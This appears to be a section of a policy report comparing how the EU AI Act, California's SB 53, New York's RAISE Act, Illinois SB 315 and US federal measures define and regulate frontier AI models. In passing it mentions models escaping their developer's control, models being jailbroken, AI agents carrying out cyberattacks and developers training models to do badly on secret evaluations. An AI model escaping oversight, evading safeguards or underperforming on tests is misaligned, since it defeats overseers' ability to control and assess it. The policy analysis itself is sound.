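National supervision also means that enforcement can begin at different times in different countries. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act, found in June that nine countries had appointed both authorities. Another 12 had appointed one of them or had plans or draft laws, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

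These delays differ from the late national laws under NIS2, because the AI Act binds companies directly even where nobody is ready to enforce it. But they have still affected companies in every country. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, and legislators gave the slow creation of national authorities as one of the reasons, along with missing technical standards. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models didn't depend on national appointments, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule in August 2026.

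### What the 2026 regulation moved to the AI Office

The same regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moves more supervision to the AI Office. The original Act already let the Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the model it is built on. The amendment makes that power exclusive and extends it to systems and models developed by different companies in the same corporate group, so a developer can't choose its supervisor by putting its chatbot into a subsidiary. The AI Office also takes over supervision of AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms or search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

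National authorities oversee some AI systems even when the developer of the underlying model also makes the system. These include AI in products that already have their own safety laws, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

| Product | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Alder's small model | AI Office |
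| Alder's chatbot, which runs on that model | AI Office |
| The same chatbot, if an Alder subsidiary provides it | AI Office |
| An AI assistant built into a designated social network | AI Office |
| A tool for judges that Alder builds on its own model | National authorities |
| Birch's recruitment tool, which runs on Alder's model | National authorities |

The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to explain what it will do. The regulation requires "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget. The Office could therefore have many more products to supervise and too few people to examine models near the systemic-risk threshold.

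Birch's position hardly changes. If it thinks Alder has broken the rules on general-purpose models, it can complain to the Commission, which opened a channel for such complaints in July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Birch answers to national authorities for its own recruitment tool. Denmark had appointed its authorities by June 2026, but Austria had not and has until the hiring rules apply in December 2027 to do so.

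## California, New York and Illinois, where the definition is written into statute

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois wrote the definition of a frontier model into statute, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue test. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, but no official in the three states clearly has that power. A developer faces almost the same test in each state because New York and Illinois copied California's wording. Neither New York nor Illinois has to copy California's later changes.

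Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

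### Three definitions and two sets of duties

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, contains three definitions that build on each other:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computation.
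- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Because the definition counts computation that a company intends to use, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. The revenue test includes affiliates, which are companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing its sales among subsidiaries.

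| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Yes, with basic facts such as its intended uses | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments too |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
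| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A frontier developer with less revenue therefore has duties but faces no civil penalty under these provisions for neglecting them.

The law also applies to models that a company never releases. Alder's trading model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so Alder is a frontier developer if the model is general enough to count as a foundation model. If Alder also passes the revenue test, it must tell California about any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using the model internally. The UK's Online Safety Act would probably not cover that model, and its position under the EU's AI Act is unclear.

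California and the EU also count computation differently. Both include fine-tuning, but only the EU explicitly counts the computation used to create synthetic training data. They also differ on when a company that modifies someone else's model is covered. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Under the EU's guidelines it becomes a provider, because it has used more than a third of the original amount. In California it probably does not become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10²⁶ operations, though the law's wording leaves some doubt.

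### One model under California and EU law

A hypothetical company, Elm, earned $300 million last year and has trained a general-purpose model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The model is below California's threshold, so it is not a frontier model and Elm is not a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue.

The same model is at six times the EU threshold, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk. If Elm offers the model in the EU, Elm has the extra duties for that category unless it can show that the model is an exception. Elm's revenue makes no difference there either.

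Suppose Elm then improves the model with reinforcement learning, using another 5 × 10²⁵ operations. California adds the two amounts:

6 × 10²⁵ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Elm now has a frontier model and must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model. It still isn't a large frontier developer, but if it belonged to a group whose other companies earned $250 million, the combined revenue would be $550 million and Elm would also have to publish a framework. If Elm had used the extra computation to train a second, separate model, neither model would have passed the threshold.

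In October 2025, shortly after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, but tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had indicated that they were far easier to hijack or to "jailbreak" (talk out of their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

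### How the legislature kept control of the definition

SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold. An early version of SB 53 would have gone further by letting the state's Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and update the definition every year (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*). But if the Attorney General found that developers with less money, or ones well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, he could only have proposed to the legislature how to respond.

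The legislature removed the power before passing the bill. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Section 22757.14 of the final law gives the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own IT projects, an advisory role instead. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the three definitions. It has to consider:

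- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a company can tell, before it trains or releases a model, that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the result.

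The Attorney General would have had to weigh much the same factors. The legislature thus kept the method for revising the definition but reserved the decision for itself.

Tests based on compute or revenue are simpler than tests of measured capability and give certainty earlier. But SB 53 does not currently require developers to publish how much compute they used, so outsiders often can't check whether a model near the threshold counts as a frontier model.

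SB 53 also instructs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which emphasizes how advanced a model is more than how dangerous it is. As training runs grow, this will usually mean raising the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) likewise argues that the definition should change as the frontier advances, and warns that a broad one burdens relatively benign models. But the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation. The department could follow its instructions and still recommend a definition that excludes those models.

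For its first review, the California Department of Technology considered only comments submitted through its online form before 1 June 2026. It told contributors that it might publish their comments under their names, but it does not seem to have published them or its first report yet.

Even a prompt recommendation would take time to become law. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. It took effect in January 2026. On the same timetable, a definition recommended at the start of 2027 would apply from January 2028. Epoch AI expects many more models to exceed 10²⁶ operations by then.

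SB 53 lets an agency change how developers comply, but not which developers must comply. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, can adopt a regulation that lets developers follow equivalent federal reporting rules instead. It must revoke the regulation if the federal rules stop being equivalent. Cities and counties can't set their own boundaries either, because the law overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

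### How New York came to use California's definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The bills then differed in their requirements as well as their definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that New York's would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, while California's focused on transparency and whistleblower protection.

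Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes New York's original tests. A model counted as a frontier model in either of two ways:

- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation.
- Its developer made it by distillation from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on computation.

A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation for training such models.

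The distillation test addressed a weakness still in the EU's compute presumption. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then $5 million buys 5 × 10²⁴, so a distilled model could qualify with a twentieth of the computation that an ordinary one needed. Alder's chatbot model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, including those used to generate synthetic data with the trading model. That would cost about $4 million, just below the $5 million threshold, so a slightly larger version would have qualified. But a start-up that spent $10 million distilling another company's model would not have been a large developer, because its total spending was too low. The clause would mainly have added models from developers that the Act already covered.

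Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced New York's tests with California's. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced them on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

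A legislature can therefore change a statutory definition quickly. New York took 80 days, while British ministers and Parliament took a year to adopt the thresholds Ofcom had recommended. But New York had two advantages that a later amendment might lack: the governor and legislative leaders had agreed on the changes before the 80 days began, and no company had yet started complying with the old definition.

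The new definition has no distillation test, contrary to the expectation in a Mondaq analysis of the December agreement. A distilled model now counts only if its training passes 10²⁶ operations, as in California. Some rich developers also avoid the heavier duties because the definition now uses revenue instead of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on research each year, has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations for $300 million, and has no revenue. It would have been a large developer under New York's original test, but under the final one it is an ordinary frontier developer with no duty to publish a framework.

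New York's coverage still differs slightly from California's. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts qualifying academic research by the state's accredited colleges and universities. California's SB 53 has no such exemption.

### What New York's new office can change

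The amended Act created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine calls DIGIT's rulemaking authority "broad", and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a power to adopt rules that implement the Act "as needed". Neither description makes clear whether DIGIT can change the definitions.

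A power to implement a statute would normally let DIGIT explain how to count operations or whose revenue to include. It probably wouldn't let the office replace 10²⁶ with 10²⁷, because the legislature set the threshold. But decisions about counting can still affect who is above the threshold. If DIGIT decided that the computation used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total, some models just below 10²⁶ would become frontier models in New York without any change to the statute, though possibly not in California.

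WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT's annual public report will include any recommended changes to the Act. This suggests that the legislature expects to make important changes itself, as in California. Unlike California's Department of Technology, DIGIT will also supervise the companies it advises on. Large frontier developers must register, file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay assessments. Companies still decide whether they meet the definition, but DIGIT can compare its list of registrants with public estimates of who has trained the largest models.

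DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, although the financial regulator's existing staff were already working on the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state may take action against those that don't, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

### Illinois and convergence by copying

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its definitions also use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Illinois does not appear to have created an annual review like California's, so someone would have to propose a bill to update the definitions without a review to prompt it.

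Despite the copied definition, the three states impose different duties. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Illinois and New York require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), some Illinois duties begin in January 2027, but the requirements for audits, safety frameworks and incident reports don't begin until January 2028.

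Legislators who copy an existing definition avoid an argument about thresholds and give companies one fewer reason to oppose the bill. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* reproduces Hochul's statement that New York's law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark". Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to align with all three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

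Biden's executive order used the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, California adopted it, and New York and Illinois followed. The three legislatures did not separately study where danger begins, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the number than three independent findings would be, and any error in it would carry over to all three statutes.

### If California changed its threshold alone

Suppose that by the end of 2027 Elm has released a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and its annual revenue has reached $800 million. Suppose also that the California legislature has adopted the Department of Technology's recommended threshold of 10²⁷ operations, effective 1 January 2028, and that the other laws have not changed.

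| Law | Threshold in January 2028 | Elm's position |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁷ | No longer a frontier developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large frontier developer; 72-hour incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Large frontier developer; annual audits begin that month |
| EU, AI Act | 10²⁵ | Model presumed to pose systemic risk |

Elm would leave California, which has the longest reporting deadline, just as the strictest duties began in Illinois. It would save little work, because it would still need a framework for the other two states. Californians could still read that framework on Elm's website, so they would lose little published information. But California's emergency office would no longer have a right to Elm's incident reports, and Elm's employees would lose SB 53's protection for reporting a danger.

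If California alone lowered its threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would cover Elm's first model, which all three states now leave out. Elm would have to publish a transparency report, which people in New York and Illinois could also read. When one state requires public disclosures, the others get much of the benefit, but this isn't true of confidential incident reports or independent audits, which go to the authorities of the state that requires them.

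New York and Illinois would each have to pass an amendment to restore a common definition. They could have avoided this by defining a frontier model as whatever California's law covers at the time, but their laws would then have changed whenever California's did, without a vote by their own legislatures. A federal definition could guide all three states, and California's department is already required to take any such definition into account. Congress has not yet adopted one, although a draft federal bill would override some state AI laws.

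### Regulating companies instead of models

All three laws use a test based on the model to identify developers and a test based on the company to decide how much they must do. In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to put the company first. They think there are serious objections to both of the usual approaches, regulating models and regulating uses. Supporters of regulating models say this places the burden on a few developers and lets everybody else use AI freely. Those who prefer regulating uses say developers need freedom to experiment without licences and technical standards.

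SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it secures its unreleased models against theft, governs itself and manages dangers from internal use. These duties concern the organisation as much as any one product. They also address some of the dangers, such as poor security at a developer, that led Ball and Ramakrishnan to favour regulating companies.

The July version of the bill was even closer to the compromise they considered, in which one sufficiently large model brings the whole developer under the law. A company that had trained one model above 10²⁶ operations would have had to identify any other foundation models its safety protocol left out and explain why. Because of its trading model, Alder would have had to include its chatbot model in the protocol or explain its omission. The final framework applies only to frontier models, so Alder can leave the chatbot model out, even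 though 60 million people use it.

The whistleblower provisions kept the broader approach, defining catastrophic risk to include all foundation models. They protect certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from that risk. An Alder employee responsible for safety could report such a danger from the small model with legal protection, although Alder's framework need not mention that model.

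SB 53 also measures a company differently from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, which counts spending on AI research and would cover Fir. The states count revenue and treat Fir as a smaller developer. Revenue is harder for a company to dispute than what counts as AI research, and a revenue test spares a struggling start-up. But revenue is a better measure of a firm's ability to pay for compliance than of the danger of its work, since a laboratory with no customers can still train a dangerous model.

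Critics object to using a company's size at all. SB 53's findings endorse the principles of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, yet its revenue test resembles the developer-level thresholds that the *Report* considered generally undesirable. Jackson (2025) explains in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that the *Report* advised legislators to consider evaluations of a model's risk and its "downstream footprint" as well as size. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, interprets this advice as a case for judging behaviour and context. On this reading, a small model that helps design malware would attract scrutiny, while a larger one used only for business analytics might not.

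That approach matches duties to risk better than a revenue test does, but someone has to find and test the small model first. California assigned no agency to test models near the boundary, and its Department of Technology reviews definitions, not individual products. Given how little testing capacity there is, compute and revenue are defensible ways to decide who must disclose information, but they are a poor basis for concluding that every model below the line is safe. Company-based regulation doesn't solve this either, because a small company can release a model that is easy to misuse.

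### Putting the laws into practice

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. SB 53 applies that idea to companies' duties, but its scope is fixed in statute. Each large developer chooses the capability thresholds in its framework and must review the framework at least once a year, so it can respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature. The law does not require a framework from developers below 10²⁶ operations, however quickly their models improve.

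*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing what they do and public bodies checking their claims. If only the richest frontier developers have to publish their risk assessments, legislators will therefore learn much less about the smaller developers they might later need to cover.

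Mistakes about scope do fairly little harm while the law mostly requires documents. A harmless developer has to write some reports if the law covers it by mistake, and a dangerous one that the law misses can still publish voluntarily. Such mistakes would matter more if California attached stronger powers to the same definition. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that Newsom had sought from a panel of experts after AI agents carried out cyberattacks. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), they include mandatory safety standards, assessments by licensed outside organisations and a power to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

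These recommendations are not binding. If the legislature gave the state a shutdown power limited to frontier models as SB 53 defines them, officials could not use it against Elm's first model, even if tests showed that the model was dangerous. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. The Department of Technology's advice on the definitions is not due until 1 January, so legislators could start drafting the new powers before reading it.

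## The US federal government, where agencies define the category and courts limit them

The 10²⁶ threshold in the California, New York and Illinois statutes comes from a federal executive order that is no longer in force. Congress has passed no law defining a frontier model, so federal definitions have so far come from presidents and executive agencies. If a president sets such a boundary by executive order, the next president can remove it with another order.

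### Biden's order and its interim thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industries important to national defence. The order required companies to report on how they trained, secured and tested "dual-use foundation models". It defined these qualitatively, as large general models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security.

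A company could not easily apply that description to its own model. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger a report, and to keep updating them. Until the Secretary did so, interim thresholds applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
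- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because such models are much smaller, and officials feared that one could help someone design a pathogen. The three states later copied the first threshold but not the one for biological models.

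In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on the training runs and clusters they had or planned. The bureau kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, adjusting the boundary less than a year after the order. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office.

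Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his administration's first day, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). The interim thresholds had taken effect and ended without public consultation. A final rule would have lasted longer, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments before it can remove a rule.

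### How an agency changes a definition

Congress usually defines the main terms of a law, and an agency then writes regulations that say more precisely what the law covers. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) describe the process in *Defining "Frontier AI"*. To make a definition binding, an agency must by default follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires it to publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them, and issue a final rule with its reasons. To change the definition later, the agency must repeat this process, known as "notice and comment".

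Agency rulemaking can take from six months to more than four years, according to estimates from several agencies. The average is 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 at the Food and Drug Administration. If the computation used to train leading models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow eightfold in 1.5 years and 128-fold in 3.5. Van Arsdale and Frazier expect a minor change to a definition to take less time, but agencies are not always quicker than legislatures. New York's legislature replaced its whole definition of a frontier model in 80 days.

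An agency can skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause" if following it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A sudden threat to national security could qualify. In a 1992 case, a federal appeals court considered an agency's weekly limits on how much of certain crops growers could sell. The agency had issued the limits under this exception for decades because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI regulator might argue that it can't predict the next model either, but a court could reply that a threshold doesn't need to be set every week.

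Congress can also make a law faster to update. It can set a timetable for updates, or let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. It can even adopt future versions of an outside document in advance, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book of medicines. Agencies have less freedom because a regulation that refers to a technical standard must specify the version. A definition based on an AI benchmark would therefore need a new rule every time the benchmark changed.

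The simplest solution is for Congress to explicitly let an agency extend the definition, as the federal pesticide law does. That law lists insects, rodents, fungi and weeds as pests, along with other forms of life that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency "declares to be a pest". The agency head can add only organisms that are harmful to health or the environment, and can't add germs living in or on a person or animal. A law on frontier AI could likewise set a compute threshold for ordinary cases and let an agency add others that pose a comparable danger.

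### What *Loper Bright* changed

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) may lead some legislators to think that the Supreme Court has ruled out such a clause. Herring companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their fishing. The statute was unclear about whether the agency could charge them. Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

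Suppose Congress requires developers of "frontier models" to register but does not define the term, and the Commerce Department issues a rule defining it as models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Elm, the invented company whose first model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, sues. Before 2024, the court would have asked whether Commerce's interpretation was reasonable, and Elm would probably have lost. Now the court would have to decide for itself what "frontier model" means in the statute, and Elm could point to three state laws and a former federal order that all use 10²⁶.

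Cavello, Garcia and colleagues edited the 2026 handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. In his introduction, Garcia writes that legislators must get definitions right themselves, "since they can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that some statutes "expressly delegate" to an agency the authority to define a particular term. For example, the minimum wage law exempts certain people who provide companionship to the elderly and lets the Secretary of Labor define who qualifies. He also cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. Under statutes like these, the agency chooses the definition, and a court determines how far the delegated power extends and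 whether the agency used it in a reasoned way.

Garcia would have been right to say only that Congress can no longer leave a decision to an agency through vague wording. If the statute in Elm's case had said "frontier models, as the Secretary defines them by regulation", Elm would have had to show that 10²⁵ exceeded the Secretary's authority or that the Secretary had no good reason for it.

Two other doctrines limit what Congress can delegate to agencies or how it must delegate. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity generation away from coal under the Clean Air Act. Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining "frontier AI" could plausibly count as a major question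 in some contexts. The risk is greatest if an agency tries to regulate AI models under an old statute that never mentions them, and smallest if Congress names frontier models and says who may define them.

Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress itself must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The courts have applied this leniently, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for breaking it since 1935. In June 2025 the Court upheld a broadly worded programme of telephone and internet subsidies by six votes to three, although some commentators had expected it to become stricter. A clause that let an agency adjust a compute threshold to match the risk of catastrophe would give far more guidance than many that the courts have upheld.

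### The classified test in Trump's voluntary framework

Trump returned to the subject with his own order on 2 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as his administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Developers can choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

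The framework defines its category by what a model can do. The evaluation measures "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models should be covered, according to Burg and Worcester's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026). The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the tests, which are classified, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. The Commerce Department, which was in charge of the definition under Biden, was added late to the agencies that officials must consult under the order.

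A capability test avoids some weaknesses of a compute threshold. Under the framework, the government has no reason to cover Alder's trading model if that model is poor at hacking, but it could cover a small distilled model that finds flaws in banking software. Like other capability tests, this one can't be applied by a developer before training, and nobody outside the government can check the decision. Keeping the questions secret makes the test harder to cheat, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them.

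That uncertainty matters less while participation is voluntary, and the order forbids a mandatory licence. But Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) warns that participation may become an industry norm. If customers or government buyers expect it, companies will have a strong commercial reason to accept a definition they can't read.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Three days before the deadline, Hess reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a final version was close, but that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary. By late November, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie,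 had listed the framework among the voluntary safeguards the administration prefers to regulation.

Because the framework imposes no duty, a developer has little to challenge in court, and the agencies can revise their tests without notice and comment. A later president could also end the framework as easily as Trump ended Biden's order.

### What the FRONTIER Act would delegate

A statute would be more durable. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would use the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states and, like California, count both the original training and later fine-tuning. It would divide frontier developers into three tiers. Its financial tests would cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

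| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Retain an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safeguards |

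These tests would classify some companies differently from the states' revenue test. Suppose Elm, with its improved model and $300 million in annual revenue, has also spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years. It would be a large frontier developer under federal law but not under California's, because its revenue is too low there. A rich laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties, as it does in New York, because they apply only to developers that meet both financial tests.

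The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, after considering factors such as inflation, training costs and advances in algorithms and hardware. The Under Secretary would also have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result.

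This is the kind of express delegation that *Loper Bright* permits, and the stated aim should satisfy the non-delegation doctrine. It also protects smaller companies, because no official could bring them under the law by changing the category's boundary. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

But the one-way power is poorly suited to the factors the Under Secretary must consider. Estimates that Epoch AI cites imply that a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026 will need only 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁵ by mid-2028. The Under Secretary could conclude that models below the threshold had become dangerous and still be unable to cover them. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants the federal government to be able to designate models by capability, as the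 European Commission can, but the bill does not grant that power.

Raising a threshold would be slow too. A new threshold could take effect no earlier than 180 days after the final rule. If the Under Secretary began work in January 2028 and took as long as the Department of Transportation does on average, the change would apply from about January 2030. By then the largest training runs could be 16 times bigger. But the delay would do limited harm, since it would only keep some companies under the law longer than necessary.

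The bill does allow quick action against an individual model. If a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. A developer could request a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, but it normally couldn't go to court until the order became final.

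These emergency orders would partly close the distillation gap. If the Secretary suspended Alder's trading model, the order would apply to any model that Alder later trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, even one trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It would not automatically apply to the small model behind Alder's chatbot, because that model already exists. The orders also could not cover Elm's first model in its original form, and neither could a California shutdown power limited to frontier models. The emergency power would become the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

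### What would happen to the state definitions

The Constitution lets a valid federal law override, or pre-empt, conflicting state laws. Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Those laws would still define a frontier model, but most of the duties attached to those definitions would be unenforceable. California's protection for whistleblowers falls outside these areas and would probably survive.

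Section 9's ban on state rules is also broader than the federal duties that would replace them. The duties apply only to frontier developers, but the ban protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Elm's original model is below 10²⁶ operations, so it would give Elm no federal duties, and California could no longer regulate it by lowering its own threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold to 10²⁷ to update the federal category, models between the two thresholds would lose their federal rules without becoming subject to state ones.

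The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), that draft would have restricted state laws for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the restriction. The July bill's restriction has no time limit, so states would have to persuade Congress to give the power back.

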